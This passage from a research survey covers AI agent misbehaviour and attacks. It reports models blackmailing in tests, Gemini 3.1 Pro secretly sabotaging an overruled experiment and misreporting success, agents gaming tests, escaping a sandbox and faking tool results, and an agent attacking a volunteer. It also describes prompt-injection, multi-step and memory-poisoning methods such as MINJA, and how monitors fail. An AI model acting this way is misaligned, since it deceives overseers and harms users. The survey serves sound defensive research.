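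Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models were willing to cancel an emergency alert that would have saved an executive's life.

The obvious objection is that the scenarios were artificial. Anthropic acknowledged that it had forced "binary choices between failure and harm" and that real deployments usually offer other options. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) takes the objection further, comparing research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. One of the ape researchers, Herb Terrace, reviewed recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs. Summerfield and colleagues ask AI researchers to rely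 less on striking anecdotes, include proper controls and avoid describing models in human terms without good reason. They argue that the evidence was too weak for strong claims in either direction, but they do not dismiss the risk.

Anthropic's later research partly supports them. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the blackmail mainly to a gap in safety training, which then consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. Outside that setting, they argue, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in fiction. In a related test of sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. So the 96% figure probably depends on the story. But a company whose real email contains threats, secrets and deadlines could still face a similar risk.

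Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on scenarios much like the test, using examples in which it behaved well. This reduced misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also contained reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. Examples in which a user faced a dilemma and the model only gave advice worked as well with a small fraction of the data. They prefer this last method because training on the test's own scenarios can stop the misbehaviour there without fixing the underlying problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

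A low rate can also mean that a model has recognised the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed the internal signals it uses to recognise that it is being tested.

Lynch and colleagues also tested newer models in new fictional scenarios. In one, the project lead at an AI laboratory has overruled an agent's objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times secretly. In one run it replaced the data the experiment depended on with zeros, reported success, and admitted the change only when the lead asked specific questions. The other 11 models interfered secretly only once in 220 runs combined, but several often interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, did so in 13 of 20 runs.

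These rates can't be used to rank models, because the researchers had searched for scenarios that produced failures and had adjusted this one against particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote that it might be in a test. But Lynch and colleagues also cite a real incident, in which a volunteer for a public software library rejected code from an agent running on OpenClaw. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to get the decision reversed.

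### Misreading, gaming and conflict

An agent can fail without an attacker through at least three mechanisms, which need different remedies. Let U(τ) measure how well a run τ serves the person the agent works for.

In a misreading, the agent tries to do well on U but estimates it wrongly, as when the assistant takes "whatever they need" literally. A clearer request, or a question from the assistant before it sends anything, would probably prevent the leak.

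In gaming, which researchers call reward hacking, the agent does well on a score R(τ) that is supposed to stand for U but doesn't match it. OpenAI gives the old example of a program that learned to collect the same targets repeatedly in a boat-racing game and never finished the race. The Hugging Face incident was mostly gaming. Clearer instructions would not have helped much, because the agents had read the rule and discussed it at length while looking for ways around it.

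Changing the tasks and the training is a better remedy for gaming. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by an OpenAI model. Those tasks are 22% of the test but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that during one of the internal model's training runs, attempts to find hidden files and probe the system's limits became more common, and training then reinforced them. So agents had learned to make such attempts before anyone gave them an impossible task.

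In a conflict of goals, the agent pursues another aim G(τ) although it recognises that this goes against what its operator wants. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this when it sabotaged the experiment. The project lead's decision was clear, and no faulty score rewarded the sabotage. An operator could still let such an agent object in an acceptable way, such as by openly refusing the task.

A single incident can involve more than one mechanism. In July, some of the agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered credentials and tools for the group, even when this lowered their own scores. That behavior is hard to describe as gaming R. It looks more like the pursuit of a goal they had picked up from other agents during the run.

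A model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its action, so reading it isn't enough to tell the mechanisms apart. Lynch and colleagues also look at which alternatives the model had and how its behaviour changes when they alter the scenario. Altering the scenario is the most informative check, but it requires access to the model. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do it for the Hugging Face incident because they couldn't query the internal model.

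### Limiting what an agent can reach

Many security practitioners would say a defender doesn't need this diagnosis. A server that refuses a connection refuses it whether the request comes from a criminal, a bug or an agent with its own plan. In the formula, a firm limit makes some trajectories in B impossible for every d, including an empty d. Information-flow rules and the CaMeL design also work this way.

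IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) takes this view of the July events, treating them as a failure of monitoring and governance in which people missed warning signs. Much of the record supports this reading. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. According to OpenAI, an alert on 27 June led responders to agents using the shared server as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring agents' written reasoning but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

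NIST, NSA and CISA recommend much the same approach. They advise operators to apply least privilege, restrict network connections to an approved list where possible, and assume that agents will often "locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The best argument for the practitioners' position is that a company can do all this before anyone has settled why agents misbehave.

This view leaves open how strong the limits need to be. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment, but the agents still got out by combining previously unknown flaws. How hard an agent pushes against a limit depends on its training, its instructions and how long it can keep trying. If changing an agent's instructions and surrounding software can make attacks 100 times less likely, the same barrier may be adequate for one agent but not for another.

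Access limits also do little to prevent harm that an agent can cause with the access its job requires. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed to edit the experiment's files to run the experiment, and it used that access for the sabotage. Monitoring might catch such a case, but it depends on accurate records. In July, about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained tool results that agents had faked. All the fakes they found were small tests, though they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

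Containment also does not show whether the behaviour will come back. According to The Decoder, METR argues for investigating whether particular training runs reinforced a failure and whether the developer's planned fixes address its cause. Both questions were outside the scope of METR's own work on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI evidently does not consider containment enough, since it is changing its training as well as its isolated environments. It plans to reward agents for recognising a broken task and stopping, and to teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources.

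The company with the leaked price list has a similar problem. Suppose it rates its assistant on how quickly suppliers reply, and the assistant sent the list to get a faster reply. If the company only blocks the file, it will still be rating the assistant on reply speed, and the assistant may next promise the supplier an early payment.

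## Does harm lie in single steps or in sequences of steps?

The company has to know which action to stop if it wants to keep its assistant from leaking prices. When someone evades a classifier, the failure is easy to locate, because one altered input leads to one wrong output. The price-list leak may not contain any single action that is wrong by itself. The company allows the assistant to open the confidential list, since the employee sometimes asks about prices, and to email the supplier, since that is part of the job. It objects only when the assistant opens the list and then emails the supplier.

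If many harms have this form, testing an agent's decisions one at a time will miss them. Human reviewers can miss them too. Microsoft's testers reached harmful results through steps that did not individually seem to need review.

### A filter without memory

Suppose a filter looks at each action by itself and either allows or blocks it. The company permits the assistant to read the price list if it writes to nobody, and to send a certain message to the supplier if it hasn't read the list. It forbids reading the list and then sending the message.

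- If the filter allows both r and m, it allows (r, m), because it judges m the same way whatever came before.
- If it blocks r, it stops the permitted run (r).
- If it blocks m, it stops the permitted run (m).

Every such filter therefore lets the forbidden sequence through or stops something the company permits. Deciding partly at random doesn't help, because a filter that allows r with probability p and m with probability q lets the forbidden sequence through with probability pq. If the company wants each permitted action to succeed at least 95% of the time, the forbidden sequence will succeed at least 0.95² ≈ 90% of the time.

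The proof assumes that m looks the same in both runs. If the message contains the whole price list, a filter might detect the list even with no record that the assistant had read it. But a filter with no information about which numbers are confidential would treat "we can do £12.40 a unit" as harmless.

Researchers do use filters of this kind. *AgentDoG* (2026) tested guard models, which judge whether text or actions are safe, by showing them one turn of a run at a time. It counted the run as unsafe if they flagged any of the agent's responses to the user, but did not count flags on its responses to the environment. In a simulation in *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), a filter without memory approved all 500 requests in a series, while the same scoring rules approved only two when they could use the agent's history. The researchers had made each request valid by itself, so this result illustrates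 the proof but adds little evidence about real agents.

### One bit of memory

A very small memory solves the company's problem. Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), used almost the same example, a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. He described a "security automaton" that watches the program's steps and stores one variable with two possible values:

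- At the start, state = 0.
- When the program reads a file, state becomes 1.
- When the program tries to send a message, the automaton allows it if state = 0 and otherwise stops the program.

The automaton permits (r) and (m) and stops (r, m) just before the message goes out. It is still a classifier, but it labels the action together with the stored state, whereas the memoryless filter labels the action alone. The proof therefore shows a limit of the memoryless filter, not of classification in general. A tester can still call it evasion when an attacker gets a forbidden action past a monitor, provided that the monitor's input includes the relevant history. Many older access rules already depend on history, and Basin et al. (2012) place them among the rules that Schneider's monitors can enforce.

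Software outside the model has to store the bit. If the assistant kept it in its own notes, someone might plant text that persuades the assistant to reset it. The rule also blocks harmless emails, because once the assistant has opened the price list, it can't email anyone for the rest of the run, even to confirm a delivery date. Schneider points out that enforcing a stricter rule always enforces the weaker one too, but may stop harmless runs.

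### Rules that one run cannot show to be broken

Schneider also proved a limit on what any such monitor can do. A monitor that watches a run and can only stop it is able to enforce nothing but "safety properties". If G is the set of acceptable runs, the rule is a safety property when, for every run τ outside G,

there is a step i such that no continuation of the first i steps of τ is in G.

For some rules, every violation becomes final at a specific step. "No sending after reading" is one such rule, because no later step can unsend the message.

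More likely, the company wants everything the supplier receives to be independent of the confidential prices, which is a rule about information flow. Suppose the assistant offers delivery on Tuesday when a rival supplier charges less than £10 and on Thursday otherwise. A supplier who knows the pattern can tell from the day whether the rival charges less than £10. Yet an email that offers Tuesday is ordinary, and so is the rest of the run. To find the leak, an investigator would have to know what the assistant would have written if the price had been different. No classifier that reads one trajectory at a time can determine whether the rule was broken, however accurate it is, because the rule concerns the whole set of possible runs.

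Schneider notes that, in practice, monitors meant to prevent information flow enforce a stricter rule that is sufficient to prevent it. CaMeL, an agent design that separates planning from untrusted data, works this way. For example, it restricts any value that an assistant computes from a price list, even if the value doesn't reveal a price.

The assistant can also cause harm by omission while taking only permitted actions, for example if it reads that the supplier has recalled a faulty part and never tells the employee. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) observes that work on guard models has mostly focused on whether an agent is doing something forbidden. The requirement "tell her eventually" is not a safety property, because the assistant could always still tell her later. Adding a deadline makes it one, but stopping the assistant at the deadline doesn't deliver the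 warning. *More Enforceable Security Policies* analyses monitors that can also insert actions, or suppress them without ending the program. These monitors can enforce more policies than Schneider's can, and one that inserts actions could send the warning itself.

The right label also depends on the employee's wishes, which she may never have stated. If the same request and run would be right under one wish and wrong under another, a monitor given only the request and the run must mislabel one of the two cases. A longer history helps only if it reveals the wish.

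### How small risks add up

Suppose each step of a run has a 1% chance of causing harm, and the steps are independent. The chance of at least one harm in 200 steps is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or about 87%. To bring the risk for the whole run down to 1%, the company would need a risk per step of about 0.005%, or one in 20,000. The same arithmetic applies to a filter's mistakes. If it wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, it will interrupt about 87% of harmless runs of that length.

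The steps are probably not independent, however, because they all use the same model, the same request and much of the same history. Without independence, a 1% risk per step could mean a risk anywhere from 1% to 100% for the whole run. The risk is 1% if one run in a hundred goes wrong at every step and the rest never do, and 100% if the failures are spread so evenly that every run contains two.

There is some evidence that failures cluster within runs. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, suggests that the models mostly check whether a task is harmful when they first see it, and rarely check again if they go ahead. A run that starts badly is then likely to continue badly, while most other runs stay harmless, so the 87% figure would be too high.

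Studies of goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given, also suggest that an agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) had agents pursue a different goal for a while, then tested whether they would return to their original one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 steps, even without additional pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted very little even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. The researchers observe that returning to the original goal requires actions very unlike those that fill the agent's context.

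These are old models, but *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found a related weakness in newer ones. When researchers gave agents a history in which a weaker agent had drifted from its goal, the agents often continued the drift instead of correcting it. An early error can therefore make later errors more likely.

A drifting agent is hard to catch by checking single steps, because each action resembles the ones before it. The 2025 study also found that agents tend to drift more by failing to act than by acting. A filter on actions has nothing to block when an agent stops doing what its original goal requires.

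### Attacks planted in one place

Much of the testing of agents uses a single piece of hostile text, the arrangement closest to evasion. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of NIST that tests AI models. CAISI's *Technical Blog* of January 2025 describes tests on AgentDojo, the simulated office environment, with an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models best at resisting such attacks. CAISI and testers from the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on a random sample of tasks, then tried them on other tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest older one. The new attacks also worked in the three other AgentDojo environments, even though they weren't designed for those environments.

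CAISI also took five harmful tasks and tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% after repeated attempts. It would have risen to almost 100% if every attempt had the same independent 57% chance of success. The tasks differed widely in difficulty, which could explain the shortfall even if repeated attempts at the same task were independent. An average over easy and hard tasks therefore poorly predicts how often repeated attempts will succeed, and an average risk per step has the same weakness.

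*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later, much larger test, a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and, in 34 of the 41 scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

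These rates are not comparable with CAISI's 81% because they count every attempt by people who were still experimenting. The number of successes against each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, so attacks kept succeeding even against the most resistant models. Dziemian and colleagues also reran 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and these succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models.

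In one scenario, a user asks an email assistant to check for urgent messages. A marketing email contains hidden instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Email assistants routinely mark messages as read, so a filter given only this action would have no basis for blocking it, though one also given the user's request might. The harm lies in a single action, but that action is harmful only because of what the user asked for.

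The competition does not show whether spreading an attack over time makes it stronger. Each attacker planted one text, and the agent responded in a single turn, in which it could call several tools. Dziemian and colleagues say that they did not study attackers who adapt over several turns. They also gave attackers unusually good information, including the full conversation and the exact target action. The models date from 2025, and the organisers have since held further rounds, most recently in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

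### Attacks spread over many steps

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for attacks that unfold over many turns, with 644 test cases in 28 simulated environments. The agents tested were highly susceptible, and defences designed for a single turn did not reliably stop the attacks. *AgentCanary* (2026) also ranks gradual attacks as the second hardest of its settings, after poisoned skills, but these attacks run over several sessions, so they depend on stored state as well as on sequence.

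*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,653 tasks that split a harmful aim into plausible steps. A language model given the complete runs classified 20.4% to 82.9% of them as harmful, depending on the agent's model and software framework. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the rate was 57.8% in one framework and 74.7% in another, so the model alone does not determine the risk.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, tested a way to detect such attacks. Their monitor, called ShadowMem, resembles Schneider's automaton, with a short written summary in place of the bit. Before each action aₜ, a small language model updates the summary zₜ, and a judge then decides:

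zₜ = update(zₜ₋₁, latest step)

decision = judge(aₜ, zₜ)

In one test, the attacker was the agent's own user, who directed it through a series of harmless-looking actions. For example, the user told the agent to find a confidential strategy document, look up an outside contact and email the document to that person. ShadowMem recorded that the document was confidential and that the contact worked for a possible competitor. It approved the first two actions and rejected the third.

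Without a defence, all the attacks in this test succeeded. ShadowMem cut the success rate to 8.3%, and the agent still completed 17 of the 18 harmless tasks (94.4%). The test set was small, with at most 41 attacks. Wang and colleagues also tested a trained judge without the summary, and 16.7% of attacks succeeded against it. They describe this judge as reading the raw trajectory, so the comparison suggests that a good summary helps. The comparison doesn't measure what history adds to a judgement of single steps.

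A second test used planted content that an attacker adapts and repeats during the run. This attack succeeded against three undefended models between 92.9% and 98.2% of the time, and never against ShadowMem. Wang and colleagues also tried a detector that classifies retrieved text as an injection or not. With GPT-4o mini, the repeated attack got past the detector 35.7% of the time, against at most 12.5% for simpler attacks. With Qwen3, it succeeded only 3.6% of the time, less often than two of the simpler attacks. Spreading an attack over several turns therefore doesn't always defeat such a detector. The detector was still nearly useless, because agents using it completed fewer than 30% of harmless tasks.

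The user's intent also matters in ShadowMem. When Wang and colleagues removed the record of the user's request from its written summary, the success rate of injection attacks rose from 0.7% to 7.5%, and the agent completed fewer harmless tasks.

The monitor did worst when the attacker made claims it could not check. In the hardest test, an automated attacker could read ShadowMem's summaries and its reasons for each refusal, and 25% of the attacks succeeded. In one of them, the user asked the agent to delete a confidential document, saying it was an outdated copy and the approved version was safe elsewhere. Deleting it would have been reasonable if that were true, and nothing in the run could show that it was false.

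Tracking the origin of data can be simpler than interpreting a run. *ROPE* (2026) tested a defence of this kind against one of the AgentLAB attacks, which spreads a malicious goal across a user's inbox, calendar and files. The attack never succeeded against any of the three models. Spreading out the attack changes what the agent reads and when, but not where a value came from. The defence still depends on history, but each piece of data has its own history attached, so the monitor doesn't have to reconstruct it from the whole run.

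### Judging the same runs with and without their history

The cleanest comparison of steps with sequences has no attacker at all. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SEAM*, wrote 600 office tasks in which the request and every screen are harmless and only their combination is dangerous. In their notation, I is the instruction, o₁ to oₙ are the screens, and

harm(I) = false, harm(oᵢ) = false for every i, but harm(I, o₁, …, oₙ) = true.

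In one task, a colleague asks an assistant to book a spa session for a client. According to one page, the session uses a hot tub at 40 °C. According to another, the client is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. In a matching harmless task, the hot tub is at 32 °C.

Zhou and colleagues showed a model either one page or the full set and asked whether it was safe to proceed. With only the client's page or only the session's page, the model could not tell harmful tasks from harmless ones (average separation score 0.00). With the full set, it scored between 0.88 and 0.92. For these tasks, the whole sequence contains information that its parts lack. The researchers selected the tasks for this property, so the result doesn't show how common such harms are.

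Having the information wasn't enough to make the agents act safely. The general-purpose open-weight and flagship models in the study completed the harmful booking or its equivalent in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. When the user stated the danger in one sentence, the rate fell to between 1.1% and 22.0%. Agents had nearly always opened the page with the decisive information, and those that reasoned in writing often described the conflict and confirmed the booking anyway. Five configurations of proprietary models from Anthropic and OpenAI caused harm in at most 3.6% of runs, but for three of them this was partly because they left much of the harmless work undone. Models flagged the danger when asked about the same screens, so a separate monitor that asks a model about them before the final step might catch much of what the agent ignores.

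A guard model that is better at judging whole runs isn't necessarily better at judging single actions. *StepGuard* (2026) scored the same guard models on both. One of them, trained on agent runs, did better than the model it was built from on whole runs but worse on single actions. A verdict on a whole run comes too late to stop an action within it, such as sending a message.

A useful monitor has to judge each pending action in light of everything that led to it. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this on the coding agents Claude Code and Codex in *Blocking at the Boundary*. In one attack, an agent processing refunds reads a false notice that an earlier refund never reached the customer. It checks the order, amount and payee against genuine records, finds they match, and later issues another refund of $3,612.59, while the rest of the task continues normally.

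The researchers collected 479 pairs of attacked and harmless runs, with 3,112 actions that had outside or lasting effects or delivered a result. Their best monitor traced each part of a pending action to its source. Using Claude Sonnet 5, it blocked 86% of the actions that advanced an attack and wrongly blocked 6% to 8% of the others. A competing monitor that received the same history blocked 44% to 47% of the attack actions and wrongly blocked 16% to 33% of the others, so having the history does not ensure that a monitor uses it well. A cruder rule, which blocked any action influenced by a source that an attacker could reach, stopped 84% to 100% of the actions that should have gone ahead, because harmless runs read the same sources.

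Even 6% is a high rate of false blocks for a long task. Runs in this benchmark averaged about three such actions, but if an agent took 50 and the monitor's errors were independent, the monitor would wrongly interrupt about 95% of harmless runs.

A monitor that sees the history must also intervene at the right moment. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had 16 models monitor 1,139 simulated runs, each with a marked interval between the first sign of danger and the step that would cause irreversible harm. The best model, GPT-4o, interrupted within the interval and named the exact type of risk in 40.74% of runs, and it interrupted too early in another 31%. The models were almost never late, so their main fault was stopping agents before any sign of danger. None of the models tested is current, and newer ones may have better timing.

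Sometimes even a complete trajectory is too small a unit to reveal harm. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that a monitor reading one conversation at a time caught attacks split across user accounts only a fifth as often as earlier attacks. A monitor that pooled evidence across accounts caught the split attacks sooner.

### What would settle the point

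Existing benchmarks can't show how much harm lies in single steps, because their designers usually decided this in advance. SEAM excludes any task in which a single screen reveals the danger. *DriftNet* (2026) reports that the TraceSafe dataset inserts a risk into exactly one step of each run, and that the ATBench dataset has no labels for single steps.

A decisive experiment would start with a broad sample of runs from ordinary use, including harmful ones that nobody had selected for their form. People who knew what each user wanted would mark the harmful runs and, where possible, the step at which the harm became unavoidable. The same monitor would judge every action four times: seeing only the action, then adding the user's request, a short summary of the run, or the full history. The researchers would compare how many harmful runs the monitor caught in each version while interrupting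 the same share of harmless runs. They would then repeat the test with attackers who knew which version they faced.

If adding the request brought most of the improvement, evasion would need only a wider definition of the input. If the summary or the full history brought a large further gain, testers would have to treat the sequence as the target of the attack. Testers would also need to check by hand the harmful runs that all four versions missed, to see whether the monitor had overlooked evidence or the runs contained none. The sample should include runs of very different lengths to show how harm increases with length, and therefore how inaccurate the 87% calculation is.

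## Do poisoning and inversion still describe attacks on agents with memory and credentials?

A monitor that reads a whole run can still miss an attack that began in an earlier run. For example, the supplier might get a false note into the office assistant's memory on Monday that misleads the assistant on Thursday. This is usually called memory poisoning, but that stretches the classic meaning of poisoning, because the attack doesn't change the model's training data or weights.

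An attacker who can make an agent email a file has little reason to use inversion to reconstruct training data from a model's outputs.

### A memory attack step by step

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe an email that falsely presents forwarding invoices to a certain address as the user's own preference. An agent without memory might forward one invoice. An agent with memory may save the preference and forward every invoice from then on. Numbering sessions instead of single steps, the attack goes like this:

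- The agent reads the email during ordinary work.
- At the end of session s, the memory software turns the run τₛ into notes and adds them to what it already holds: Mₛ = U(Mₛ₋₁, τₛ).
- In a later session t, the software retrieves the notes that best match the user's request uₜ: cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, uₜ).
- The model receives cₜ along with the request, and forwards an invoice.

Here U is the memory system's procedure for writing and ρ its procedure for retrieving. The attacker takes part only in the first step.

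The attack persists like poisoning, because the attacker corrupts stored information once and the effects continue without further access. It also resembles evasion in its timing, because the hostile text arrives during deployment through an ordinary input. The model later reads the stored note as part of another input.

### Whether saving a note counts as training

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that conventional backdoor attacks don't apply to memory records, because these records, unlike training data, only serve as examples while the model is running.

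But classic poisoning never required neural-network weights. The dictionary attack on the spam filter SpamBayes corrupts only a table of word counts, which a person could read. Like that table, an agent's memory is a stored record of experience that changes later behaviour. If we count the weights and the memory together as what the system has learned, each saved note is a small training step, and training continues as long as the agent saves notes.

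More importantly, a single poisoned record can affect an agent more than a classifier. SpamBayes scores each word using all the messages it has learned from, so one poisoned email among thousands changes little. An agent retrieves a few notes (three to five in Dong and colleagues' tests) and reads them in full, so one poisoned note can determine an action if the agent retrieves it. If the agent retrieves k notes, a poisoned one has no effect when k others match the request better. The attacker therefore needs a good match rather than a large share of the data, and a few relevant, legitimate notes may protect the agent better than thousands of irrelevant ones.

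### Attacks by someone with an account

AgentPoison (2024) closely resembled a backdoor attack on a classifier. According to Dong and colleagues, the attacker wrote records directly into the agent's memory, each pairing a trigger with a harmful output, and the attack worked only if a later request contained the trigger. Few real attackers can edit an agent's memory or another person's request.

Dong and colleagues' own attack, MINJA, needs only an ordinary user account, but it assumes that all users share one memory. In one version, the attacker wants a hospital's agent to answer questions about patient A with patient B's data. The attacker asks about A and adds a claim that A's records are now stored under B. The agent uses this claim in its reasoning, then saves the question and the reasoning. The attacker repeats this with shorter and shorter claims until the saved questions look normal.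 When someone else asks about A, the agent retrieves the saved questions and reasoning as examples to follow.

Chu's survey quotes MINJA's injection success rate of 98.2%, which is how often the agent produced the planned reasoning in response to the attacker's own questions. The attack succeeded on other users' questions 76.8% of the time on average, with rates from 57.0% to 98.9% across combinations of agent, model and dataset.

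The attack succeeded less often when memory held more legitimate records. On one hospital dataset, its success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of legitimate queries rose from 25 to 100, but it stayed above 80% on another hospital dataset and a shopping task. Dong and colleagues suggest that questions in the first dataset are short and alike, which makes it harder for the planted records to stand out.

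*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports a steeper drop. When the memory started with six honest records, only two of which concerned the victim, MINJA's success rate fell from 62% to 6.67% with GPT-4o mini, and from 52.94% to zero with a small Llama model. The test used only one pair of patients. The Llama result suggests that competition for retrieval doesn't fully explain the drop, because that model still accepted the planted records almost every time. Sunil and colleagues think it followed the correct examples it had retrieved alongside the planted ones.

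### Attacks by someone who can only send a message

In most of the 2026 tests, the attacker has no account and can only supply something for the agent to read. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, sent emails and calendar invitations to office agents that already remembered a simulated week of work. Across five memory designs and four models, the agents saved the planted content about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time. The least vulnerable design treats memories as examples of past attempts rather than established facts, and agents using it acted on the planted content in 28% to 63% of tests, depending on the model.

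How often an agent saves false memories can depend heavily on the model. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid false memories about the user in documents. GPT-5.5 saved them up to 99.8% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 that were meant to change an agent's actions.

The software around the model also affects how easily an agent's memory can be poisoned. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, ran the same model in two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. OpenClaw saved the planted content in 34.25% of tests and Hermes in 66.67%. Once saved, the content influenced a later session 17.40% of the time in OpenClaw and 64.70% in Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Hermes is easier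 to poison because it saves information more freely and loads its memory into every new session, features that also make it useful on long projects. OpenClaw consults its memory only when the agent decides to search it.

Yang and colleagues followed planted text through sequences of up to 60 tasks, using five memory systems. With the system called A-MEM, the text entered memory in 98.9% of runs. The agent retrieved some of it in 89.8% of later sessions and acted on it in 23.4% of those, so it affected

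0.898 × 0.234 ≈ 0.21

or 21% of later tasks. Graphiti, another system, saved the text almost as often but retrieved it in only 33.4% of later sessions, and it affected 7.8% of tasks. In one run that the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the text word for word, but its search returned only extracted facts, which left the text out.

When a language model tuned the wording for each memory system, the share of affected tasks rose in all five, to between 9% and 46%. The attack was much weaker when the agent already remembered about 50 ordinary conversations, affecting between 0% and 5.3% of later tasks. Letta had been the most vulnerable to the tuned text, but was now the only system with no affected tasks. Low rates per task can still add up. With Memora, the system at 5.3%, the attack succeeded at least once in 45% of the sequences.

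### Poisoning, contamination or prompt injection

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MemHarmBench*, call the threat "cross-session prompt injection", which classes it as a form of evasion. In their example, an imported note tells an agent to name a different company as the recipient in future expense summaries. Someone deletes the note, but the agent has already saved the rule and later produces a tidy summary with the wrong recipient. Once agents had saved such rules from outside content, they followed them in 59% to 76% of later tasks, depending on the agent and model. In about 56% of cases, the agent followed the rule and completed the task, and its run showed nothing odd. These rates exclude cases where the agent didn't save the rule, and the first task had explicitly asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention.

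Injection detectors catch only some memory poisoning, which suggests that it is more than prompt injection with a delay. Torres and colleagues found that a detector built on GPT-5.4 mini flagged 85% of planted messages worded as commands, but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. The best detector that Dash and colleagues tested caught 84% of attacks with obvious signs, such as explicit commands to remember something, and 42.5% of those without. Adapting it to memory attacks didn't help. An email falsely saying that a colleague's address has changed contains no instruction to detect, only the kind of false data that attackers have always used for poisoning.

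The effect of planted text in the first session is also a poor guide to its effect later. With all five memory systems in Yang and colleagues' tests, the tuned text influenced later tasks more often than the task in which the agent first read it. With A-MEM, the rates were 44% for later tasks and 19% for the first. A tester who treated the attack as ordinary injection and stopped after one session would have missed most of the danger.

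A check on each note before the agent saves it has limits too. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, give an example with three notes: a company has two environments for deploying software, the new one is faster, and the new one has a certain address. Each is plausible, but together they lead an agent to send the company's software to the attacker. Gao and colleagues measure this by removing notes and comparing the agent's answers. If Δᵢ is the change from removing note i, and Δᵢⱼ the change from removing both i and j, the interaction is

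Ωᵢⱼ = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − Δᵢⱼ

Suppose removing a note scores 1 if the attack then fails and 0 if it still works. Ω is the sum of the scores for removing each note alone, minus the score for removing both. If the attack needs both notes, removing either one stops it, so Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If only one note matters, Ω = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Checks made when a note was saved worked fairly well against single false notes, but were much less reliable when the harm depended on a combination of notes or on a later trigger. Clean-label poisoning poses a similar problem for people who filter training data.

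In *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026) use another name, "memory contamination". Their tests begin with a memory that already contains the hostile content, so the name describes a condition rather than an attacker's action. This is only weak evidence that "poisoning" no longer fits, because they keep "memory poisoning" as an equivalent label in their results and call the matching attack on an agent's skills "skill poisoning".

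### Agents that rewrite their own skills

The boundary between memory and training nearly disappears when an agent improves its own procedures. Hermes can turn a finished task into a skill, which it reuses and revises. Dash and colleagues included a harmful step in some tasks. Hermes saved the step as part of a skill in 58% of tests, and the step affected a later session in 62% of those. The researchers also warn that Hermes treats any step that runs without an error as validated, so later revisions can build on the harmful one.

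This process has most of the parts of training. The finished tasks are the data, the absence of errors is the feedback, and the revision is the update. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, write the update as

θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, τₜ, rₜ)

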